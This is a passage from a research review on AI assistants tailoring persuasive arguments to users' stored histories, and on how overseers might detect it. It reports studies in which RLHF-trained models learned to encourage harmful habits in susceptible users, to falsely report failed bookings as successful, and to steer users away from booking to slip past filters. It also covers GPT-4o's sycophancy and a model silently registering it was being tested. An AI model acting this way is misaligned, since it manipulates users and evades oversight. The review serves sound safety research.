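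In both experiments, people rated appeals by human writers about equally persuasive whether they were matched, general or mismatched. Perhaps GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals were rated lower because it followed the profiles more closely than human writers did. People rated its matched appeals no higher than its general ones, so by this measure tailoring brought no benefit to offset the risk of a wrong profile.

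The effect on donations was less consistent. In the first experiment, participants who donated gave a larger share of their donations in response to matched appeals than to mismatched ones, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. In the second, matched appeals raised only about a quarter of a cent more than general ones, and mismatched appeals raised almost as much as general ones. The stakes were very low, because participants were dividing a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities.

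Few real mistakes would be as bad as getting every trait wrong. An assistant might think Frank is conservative when he votes for the left, but it would probably still know his age. He could also correct the assistant in conversation, whereas nobody can correct a charity's post that way. But a wrong entry in an assistant's memory can affect many answers before anyone notices. Zaman and Garimella's model misclassified half of the women in its sample as men, so mistakes about basic traits may be common in assistants that rely on inference. A model that tailors its arguments to such guesses could easily be less persuasive than one that ignores its users' histories.

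### Adaptation that people can't see

Participants in most trials don't know that a model has information about them, and neither would most users whose assistant tailored its arguments unasked. Wei and colleagues used their sensor-equipped chatbot to test whether telling people makes a difference. Each participant had four conversations, and halfway through, the researchers told them that the chatbot could use readings of their heart rate and pupil size.

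After the announcement, the adapting chatbot's lead in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a lead small enough that chance could explain it. Over the whole experiment, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with adaptation and 12 of 46 without it. Unlike the lead in ratings, this difference didn't clearly change after the announcement.

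If that pattern is real, disclosure lowers people's opinion of a tailored argument without reducing its effect on them. One participant said they knew the chatbot was using their signals but couldn't tell how. Ruth would be in the same position if her assistant displayed a notice that it had used her memories. She would know that her history had shaped the answer, but not that it was the reason for the passage about her children.

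The evidence for this is weak, however. The announcement always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or familiarity could account for the lower ratings. With 24 people, the experiment could also have missed a real change in how far opinions moved. The chatbot's more assertive style, rather than the readings, may also have persuaded people. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of the participants about the adaptation from the start.

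In a more covert field study on the forum ChangeMyView, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies without telling users, and tailored some of the replies to traits that a model had inferred from each user's posting history. This resembles an assistant working from user history more closely than any laboratory trial does, since the traits came from ordinary writing and the users had come to the forum for their own reasons. But the users hadn't agreed to take part, the study drew strong ethical objections, and it remains unpublished. Its results are weak evidence until other researchers can examine the methods and data.

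### Five days of personal advice

Personalisation may have little effect in a single conversation, because people tend to trust advisers more as they get to know them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a model about their relationships. For one group, the model had no information about the person. For another, it had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and for a third, it had summaries of their earlier sessions.

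The researchers gave both personalised models guidance on how to use personal information, but did not give them a conclusion to argue for. The trial is therefore closer to everyday use than the debates were. But it is debatable whether any tailored persuasion counts as unrequested, because the models had a general instruction to personalise.

Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model as the week went on, and equally so. To test for over-reliance, the researchers asked participants on the last day to list unusual uses for a household object and had the model suggest some impossible ones. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. Participants whose model had memory did accept more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the many other comparisons.

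On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them before they trust it. That can't explain the memory group's result, because there were no earlier sessions to summarise yet. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this group's model had no more information about users than the control group's and differed only in its instructions.

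On the first day, the memory group's model was instructed to personalise but had no information about the user. Many studies lack this condition, which arose here by accident. The questionnaire group's model had the same instruction plus a detailed profile, and the result was almost the same. Most of the first-day reluctance therefore seems to come from how the instructions made the model talk, with little added by what it knew about the user.

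Results from later days also show little sign that personal knowledge makes advice more persuasive. Willingness to take advice rose in every group. It rose slightly faster in the questionnaire group, which had started lower and made up roughly half of the gap. In the memory group it rose no faster than in the control group, although the model learned more about these participants every day. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also measured willingness to follow advice in general, which might not change even if a tailored argument changed someone's mind on one question.

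The number of personal details in participants' messages did grow faster in the memory group than in the control group, although both groups reported sharing similar amounts. This result is also exploratory. If it holds up, a model with memory would gradually collect more material for tailoring from users who didn't notice they were supplying it.

### When a small average matters

The average gain of 0.43 points from personalising is small, but Hackenburg and colleagues argue that small effects can be important at scale. Suppose a million people hold opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes for a policy. Moving everyone up by 0.43 points would turn about 4,300 opponents into supporters, enough to decide a close vote. The general argument would turn about 85,000, so using a model to persuade people at all would matter about twenty times as much as personalising its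 arguments.

This calculation assumes that the gain lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the gain from personalisation faded at the same rate, which nobody has tested, 1,500 to 1,800 of the 4,300 new supporters would remain.

It also assumes that the model pushes everyone in the same direction. If an assistant argued for the carbon tax with every user, many small effects would add up to a large one. If it argued for the tax with half its users and against it with the rest, the effects on the vote would largely cancel out, though it would still have influenced each person.

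We also can't estimate the total effect by multiplying the gain from one conversation by the number of conversations people have. The second tailored argument for a carbon tax probably adds less than the first, and paid participants will discuss politics for longer than most people would choose to. Even over eight weeks, the covert experiment on universal basic income moved opinions only a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did. To show convincingly that the gains add up across conversations, researchers would need to run a trial in which people use an assistant for their own purposes, with personalisation switched on for a random half of them, and measure opinions or choices months later.

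A small average could also hide a large effect on a few people. An average of 0.43 points could mean that personalisation moves everyone by that much, which would do little harm to anyone, or that it moves one person in 50 by 21.5 points and has no effect on the rest. Those few might include people like the ChatGPT user whose stored memories recorded that they relied heavily on its advice. An average would also hide whether a model singled out susceptible users.

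The case for tailoring depends on whether some people respond much more to a tailored argument than to a general one. Showing that some people are easier to persuade doesn't establish this. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole, partly because they had further to go. Someone who is easily persuaded by any argument may be moved no further by one written for them.

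Searching existing data for such a group is unreliable, because anyone who compares enough subgroups will find a large difference by chance. Even if researchers choose two equal-sized groups in advance, detecting a difference between them as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. On the rough figures above, that would be over 170,000 conversations, nearly twice as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

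If researchers could identify a very susceptible minority beforehand, they could recruit only those people and randomly give them tailored or general arguments. A gain of 21.5 points would be obvious with 300 participants. These trials all recruited from general online panels or, in Wei and colleagues' case, a university, so they don't show how tailoring affects people who are lonely, frightened or dependent on an assistant for advice.

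## Why might training teach a model to tailor unasked?

Training could produce tailored persuasion without anyone intending it. Developers train assistants partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and different people approve of different things. If the model's input shows what kind of person is asking, the model may earn the most approval by answering each kind of person differently.

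### Two kinds of user and two answers

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings of its advice about statins. Half the users are like Ruth and half like Daniel. The assistant can recommend the drug by appealing to family or by giving figures. The table shows invented approval rates.

| | Family answer | Figures answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users like Ruth | 90% | 60% |
| Users like Daniel | 40% | 80% |
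| Average if everyone gets this answer | 65% | 70% |

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer does best by giving the figures, which scores 70%. One that can tell users apart gives each of them the answer they prefer and scores 85%. Tailoring therefore scores 15 points more than the best single answer, even though nobody asked for it.

Some incentive to tailor remains even if one group is tiny. If only 2% of users were like Ruth, giving everyone figures would score 79.6% and tailoring would score 80.2%. The assistant also has to be fairly sure which kind of user is asking. The family answer gains 30 points with a user like Ruth and loses 40 with a user like Daniel, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of a user like Ruth is above 4/7 (about 57%). A user's history can make the assistant that confident.

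Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training responds to such incentives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices to score answers, and training then favours high-scoring answers while keeping the assistant close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y to input x with a probability proportional to

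π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. The input x includes any user history, so the same training can make an answer more likely for one user and less likely for another. Suppose the original assistant gives each answer half the time, the approval rates serve as rewards, and β is 5. Training then raises the probability of the family answer to 82% for users like Ruth and lowers it to 12% for users like Daniel.

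The formula multiplies the original model's probability of giving each answer, so an answer that model never gives keeps a probability of zero. Real training only approximates the formula, but it still depends on the model sometimes producing the rewarded behaviour by chance.

Approval is also different from persuasion. Ruth might give a thumbs-up to a touching answer and still not take the drug. Training on approval therefore teaches a model which reasons people like, and these are only sometimes the reasons that change their minds. Rewarding a model for what users do afterwards, such as buying something, would train persuasion more directly.

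### A model that learned to target 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models in four simulated settings and were the first to show that training on user approval can produce targeting.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
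| Booking help | Hiding a booking error | To report failed bookings as successful, or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

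At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Each user came with an "AI memory" entry listing their age, job, history and character traits. The entries described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving normally with the rest.

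This is targeting, but closer to sycophancy than to value-matched argument, because the susceptible users got different advice. The setting with risky actions is closer to persuasion, since users there were undecided and the model made them more likely to act. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in that setting was unrealistic, and they tested the 2% minority only in the therapy setting.

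In follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible, the model learned to target them using little information. In one, the only sign of susceptibility was a favourite colour. Users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement, while users who liked blue didn't. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible in its memory, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another experiment, both groups opened with identical messages and had no memory entries, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

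### Where the remedies failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training material. But the model scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, such as by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed much of this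 even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors.

Filtering would probably work even less well on tailored arguments like Ruth's, because nothing in her answer, judged alone, would justify removing it.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also didn't detect the problem. A model scored about the same before and after training in which 2% of users were susceptible, which makes sense because the test questions didn't contain the traits that triggered the harmful behaviour.

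### Simulated users, small models and real reactions

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in real products. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences into the simulation, and those users' memory entries described the weakness almost openly. The training method may also have given these users extra weight. Only the top sixteenth of conversations counted as positive examples, so if susceptible users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied up to a third of those examples despite being only 2% of users. They might have less influence in a product that learned from every thumbs-up.

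Model size is a weaker objection, because harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though that check didn't cover the 2% minority. All these models are small and old by current standards. A stronger model might recognise susceptible users more easily, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

The researchers argue that their result requires only a small fraction of real users to reward harmful behaviour, which is more plausible than most users doing so. They also cite a contemporary study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators about whether answers were correct. That study supports the general concern about feedback but didn't involve information about individual users.

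Meta has since trained a model on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. The version they trained most heavily on this reward got 28% more hearts in a live test. Users put hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the increase was roughly 280 hearts per million messages. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

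The new model was more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also sometimes said goodbye unprompted, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Training on real people's approval can therefore produce behavior that nobody wanted. But Han and colleagues didn't check whether the model treated different kinds of users differently, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real people.

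### Does human feedback cause ordinary sycophancy?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that models' answers to multiple-choice questions tended to match the views of users who introduced themselves with a short biography or a stated view. The researchers suggested that flawed human preferences might be the cause.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined that explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five assistants, then analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the odds much. People also favoured truthful answers.

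Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers, two forms decreased. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human approval can't have been the only cause.

In more recent work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues weaken the explanation further by examining whether the user deserved agreement. They studied three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, with exceptions that depended on who was judging. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer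 by 23.4 points, while annotators for another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

AI judges can also push a model towards agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded answers for validating the user's views. A small Llama model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

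Feedback from paid annotators also does little to teach a model to tailor. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on people in general. That limit doesn't apply when the feedback comes from users whose history is in the model's input.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

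OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

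This is the best-known case in which user feedback appears to have made a widely used assistant worse, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. The explanation also concerns flattery and agreement, not arguments tailored to individual users.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the problem before release. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead. A trial that measures approval can't reveal a fault that people approve of, and Ruth would probably have rated her answer highly.

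### Do people prefer answers that use their memories?

If rewarding approval can encourage models to misuse memory, a better reward might teach them to use it well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an attempt to base such a reward on the judgements of 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair was written with the person's stored memories and the other without them. The researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a substantial difference.

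| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People showed no clear preference for memory, and liked it less when the model used it aggressively. In one case, a user asked when to work on a presentation. The answer with memory suggested noon because the user tends to be most productive then, but the user much preferred the general answer.

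Automatic judges chose answers with memory far more often than people did. On the comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time as a judge, and an existing reward model chose it 81% of the time when it could see the memories. A developer who trained an assistant with such judges would reward it for bringing up personal details more often than users want.

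The new reward model predicted people's choices correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. People who repeated the task three days later were about as consistent with themselves, making the same choice in 73.9% of cases where they had felt strongly. The model combines 12 features of each comparison, giving the most weight to the number of headings and the length of the answer. Three other features concern memory: whether the memories are relevant to the question, whether they justify what the answer assumes about the user, and whether the answer assumes too much.

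None of the 12 features measures flattery or agreement, so the model can't reliably distinguish a relevant use of memory from a flattering one. It scores the relevance of memories without using either answer. Ruth's memory of her father is relevant to a question about statins whether the assistant uses it to explain her risk or to frighten her. The model also slightly rewards answers that commit to a recommendation instead of listing alternatives, which could favour persuasive answers.

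The underlying data also measure only approval, because participants chose the answer they would rather receive. Their choices are a better guide to what people like than an automatic judge's opinion, but to separate relevance from flattery, researchers would also need to record whether each use of memory improved the advice. Researchers haven't yet used this reward model to train an assistant, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

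### Copying human writers

A model might also tailor its arguments without any reward for doing so. Language models first learn by predicting human writing, and people adapt what they write to their readers. Doctors mention children when advising patients who are parents, and fundraisers write differently to churches than to businesses. A model that has learned these patterns could continue them whenever its input describes a reader. Fine-tuning on persuasive text could strengthen this tendency, also without rewarding influence.

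Research on sycophancy gives this explanation some support. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, although *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training. The models already tended to accept the user's framing after the initial text prediction stage. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply in the next stage, when the models learned from example answers. Overall sycophancy was higher at the end of training than at the start in every family, so later stages also contributed to it.

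Models can also pick up sycophancy from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B gave in to users more than twice as often after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most preferred answers came from a strong model and most rejected ones from a weak model. The difference between two such models' sycophancy rates predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that researchers could not find a sycophancy signal in that data, even when an LLM judge labelled the answers. An assistant could perhaps pick up a habit of tailoring in the same way, from answers that look harmless individually.

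The favourite-colour experiment is the best evidence that reward can produce targeting by itself. Human writers don't single out people who like red and encourage their bad habits, so the model can't have copied that rule. But the experiment doesn't show that reward explains tailoring by any existing assistant.

Both explanations could be right. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, reward multiplies whatever the original model already does, so the model could first produce tailored arguments by copying, and approval could then make them more common.

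The best remedy depends on why the model tailors. If it learned by copying how people persuade, it will probably use familiar appeals, and training it on different example answers might change the habit. If it learned from reward, it could discover appeals that no human writer would think of, and more training could make them more effective. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when an answer agrees with the user. That might reduce sycophancy, but it wouldn't affect arguments matched to the user's values.

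### An experiment to tell them apart

To separate the explanations, researchers could make several copies of a model not yet trained on approval, then train each copy on approval from different people. Each copy would then answer the same questions for users with different histories, and the researchers would keep only the questions on which that copy gives every user the same recommendation.

| Source of approval | Expected if models copy human writers | Expected if reward causes tailoring |
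|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | Tailoring already present | Little or no tailoring |
| A random user, not the one in the history | Little change | Little or no tailoring |
| The user in the history | Little change | Tailoring appears or grows |
| A user with the opposite tastes | Usual tailoring remains | Tailoring reverses |

In the last condition, parents would reward arguments based on figures and engineers would reward appeals to family. If the model began giving engineers the family argument, reward would be the only plausible reason. The second condition is just as important because it gives the model the same amount of training on approval, but with approval unrelated to the user's history. If tailoring were present from the start and increased only in the third condition, both explanations would be partly right.

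This experiment would show what training can do to one model. To learn what happened to an existing assistant, researchers would need to measure tailoring in versions saved before and after each stage of its training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar study of how models yield to pressure from users, using 741 saved versions from 30 lines of open models. Researchers could add user histories to the same design. Only the developers of the leading commercial assistants have the saved versions of those assistants and know which stages used feedback from people whose histories the model could see.

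## What could oversight detect?

An auditor who read Ruth's conversation about statins would find sound advice, a true account of her father's death and a kind remark about her children. Daniel's conversation would look just as harmless. The tailoring is in the difference between the two answers, so even a careful auditor can miss it by reviewing conversations one at a time. Overseers can look for it in several other ways, each of which needs a different kind of access.

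| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying questions with another history | Changes in conclusions or reasons | Effects that build up over a conversation | A copy of the whole system, and real or test histories |
| Labelling persuasion techniques | Crude pressure, or uneven treatment of groups | Reasons that look ordinary | Conversation logs |
| Reading the model's internal activity | What the model has registered about a user | Whether that changed the answer | The model's internals |
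| Inferring stored facts from choices | Facts that affect recommendations | Facts that affect only the reasons | Ordinary use of the assistant |
| Logging retrieved memories | Which facts the model had in front of it | Which of them mattered | The operator's records |

### Replaying a question with another history

The most direct method is to test a working product by removing or swapping the user's history. A developer could do this for a sample of real questions and count how often the main reason the model gives changes. This can expose tailoring even when no reader would find the argument suspicious.

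If the developer has since updated the model, system prompt, retrieval software or stored memories, the replay tests a different assistant. Replays also work best on the first answer in a conversation. Ruth's next message depends on the answer she read, so there is no record of how she would have replied to the answer Daniel got. The auditor would have to simulate her reply, and simulated users don't always respond as people do.

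Replays also raise a privacy problem. Rerunning Ruth's question means processing details of her prescription and her father's death for a purpose she never intended, and a swap pairs her history with a stranger's question. A developer can limit the exposure by running everything on its own systems and releasing only totals, but outsiders must then trust its choice of questions and its scoring. An outside auditor could instead use test accounts, or histories donated by volunteers as in Dash and colleagues' study. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could write the questions and scoring rules, the developer could run them on randomly chosen accounts, and the auditor could inspect some accounts whose owners agree.

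The amount of computation an audit takes depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose Ruth's history raises the share of answers that lead with family from 10% to 20%. An auditor needs about 200 answers with her history and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which is a lot of computation for one question from one person.

Measuring tailoring across a whole product can take far fewer answers per person, because chance differences between individual answers average out. The average share of family arguments can miss this tailoring, because it might not change if the assistant uses them more with parents and less with engineers. A better test is to find two users who asked the same question and got the same recommendation, show a judge both histories and both answers in random order, and ask which answer went to which user. Guessing would be right half the time.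 If judges do much better than that over thousands of pairs, the assistant is fitting its answers to its users, although the test doesn't show whether that is objectionable.

### How large a difference is too large?

Some differences are good practice, such as Ruth's answer mentioning her father's heart attack, so the auditor needs a threshold above zero.

An auditor could count only the reasons that are irrelevant to what the user should do. Raters who don't know which history the assistant had could read Ruth's medical facts and mark each reason as relevant or irrelevant to whether the drug suits her. Suppose 10 of 100 answers lead with family when the assistant has no history, and 45 of 100 do when it has Ruth's. If the raters mark the family reason as irrelevant in 8 of the 10 and 30 of the 45, her history has added 22 percentage points of irrelevant family appeals. The auditor compares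 that figure with a limit chosen beforehand, perhaps 10 points.

Raters will disagree about some cases, such as the mention of Ruth's children. The auditor should publish how often they disagree, because an average alone would hide this.

The limit could be based on how much doctors tailor their advice. A panel of doctors could advise Ruth and Daniel from the same notes, and the auditor could measure how much the doctors' reasons differ between the two. It would be hard to fault an assistant for tailoring less than conscientious doctors do. But an assistant's habits may affect millions of people, compared with a few thousand for a doctor's, which is an argument for a stricter limit. That argument is even stronger when the operator profits from the user's decision.

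The auditor should set the limit and the scoring categories before seeing any results, because searching enough questions will turn up some differences by chance.

### Monitors that label persuasion

It takes fewer resources to have an LLM judge read live conversations and flag persuasive techniques. The judge needs only the logs, and it can catch false urgency or an exaggerated danger without comparing users.

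The main weakness of monitoring is that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains objectionable tailoring, and the monitor flags 90% of those conversations and 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and 1,998 of the 99,900 other conversations. Only about 4% of the 2,088 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

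Counting alarms won't reliably show how common the behaviour is either. With no real cases, the same monitor would still raise about 2,000 alarms, only 88 fewer. If its false-alarm rate were actually 2.1% instead of 2%, it would raise about 100 more, which is larger than that difference.

The monitor is more useful as a first filter. Replaying only the 2,088 flagged conversations, with 400 answers each, takes about 835,000 answers, compared with 40 million for the full set. But this skips every conversation the monitor doesn't flag, and it probably wouldn't flag Ruth's.

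The 90% and 2% are also meaningful only if each conversation has a correct label. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), GPT-4 and a person labeled the strategies in conversations where one person asks another to give to charity. Although they had only three categories to choose from (appeals to logic, emotion and credibility), their agreement was just 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

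Unreliable labels can still reveal a pattern across many users. If parents who ask about statins get family appeals three times as often as others who ask the same question, random labelling errors probably don't explain the difference. But parents may mention their children when they ask, so the operator would need a replay to show that the stored history caused the difference.

### Reading the model's picture of the user

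An overseer with access to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can look there for information about the user. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from those numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 Chat, an open model. To get conversations with users whose traits they knew, they had language models play users with assigned traits. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

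They also tested whether this activity could affect the answers. They used a second set of probes to push the model's activity towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, such as older adults and adolescents, while it answered 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the groups for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers pushed its activity towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. Nothing in that answer would show a user why the option was missing.

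Chen and colleagues built the probes into a dashboard that shows the model's estimates of the user's traits beside the chat. Users can set a trait and see how the answer changes. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried it and reported that it helped them notice biased behaviour and feel more in control. The group was small and unusually technical, but the dashboard gave users a way to compare answers, which an ordinary chat lacks.

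### Could the wording alone explain the probes?

A probe can score well because the conversation reveals the trait. If a user mentions a pension and grandchildren, almost any classifier could guess their age. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training ordinary text classifiers on short strings from the same conversations, with no access to the model's activity. The classifiers were 92% to 98% accurate, and the main published probes all fell within the margin of error.

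Garg proposes scoring a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy achievable from simple features of the text, and the ceiling is the best accuracy achievable from the full input. U is the fraction of the gap between them that a probe covers, and some well-known probes score high on it. One set, trained on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true, was 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. A text classifier trained the same way was 49% accurate, about the same as guessing. With a ceiling of 1, U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. For user traits, the floor is so close to the ceiling that a probe can barely improve on simple text features.

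Garg concludes that these conversations can't show whether the model has an internal picture of the user. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes weren't just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers of the network. Garg's result weakens that argument, since deeper layers may only arrange information from the text in a form that a simple probe can read more easily. A better test would use conversations whose wording reveals less about the user. When Garg trained the text classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which leaves more room for a probe to outperform them.

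The Hawaii result is separate evidence because it came from changing the model's activity, not from reading it. But it shows only that pushing that activity in a certain direction can change an answer. The model might not use that direction in the same way when no one intervenes.

If wording reveals a trait as well as a probe does, as the critique suggests, an auditor does not need the model's internals to show that the assistant could have guessed that Ruth is a parent. Internal access is more useful for finding out whether the guess changed the answer she received. The auditor could suppress the activity associated with having children, keep the text the same, and see whether the family argument disappears. The test could also cover conclusions that appear in no stored entry, such as a fear of dying young. It would work only if the auditor had found the right activity and could suppress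 it without disturbing anything else.

### Reading persuasion inside a model

Developers can also use probes to look for the persuasion itself. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to identify whether a listener had been persuaded, the listener's personality and the speaker's strategy. They needed only about 100 invented examples per category. The probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already produced, so a developer could check every turn of every conversation.

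The results were mixed. In one conversation about a charity, the persuasion probe's estimate dropped sharply when the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the two exchanged polite goodbyes. No method was best for every personality trait. For persuasion strategies, the probes produced an overall mix of labels closer to that of GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model, than Llama did when asked directly, but GPT-4.1 nano's labels may themselves be wrong.

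An analysis by Jaipersaud and colleagues comes close to a detector for tailoring. They correlated the listener's personality with the speaker's strategy across whole collections of conversations, and found that speakers appealed to emotion more with extraverted listeners. An operator could run the same calculation on an assistant's conversations to see whether its strategies vary with its users' traits. But the different methods disagreed widely on extraversion. The small Llama model was also processing conversations written by people or other models, so the experiment doesn't show that probes would detect persuasion while a model is doing the persuading.

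Probes find only the traits that someone trained them to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative developed at Anthropic. One copy of a model turns internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions included traits that a model could infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. They also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but hadn't said so in its output.

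A description could therefore mention that a user seems frightened even if nobody had thought to look for fear. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible one can be wrong. Garg's question applies here too, because a reader of the conversation might have guessed the same traits.

Anthropic has a practical reason to develop such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that as a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, overseers may learn less from its outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's written reasoning may therefore contain no note such as "mention her children", even if knowing about the children influenced its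 answer.

Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations in production to detect unwanted behaviour in general, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tailored advice is harder to detect than a cyberattack, because the same internal description, "the user has young children", would appear whether the advice was considerate or exploitative.

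### Working out what an assistant knows from its choices

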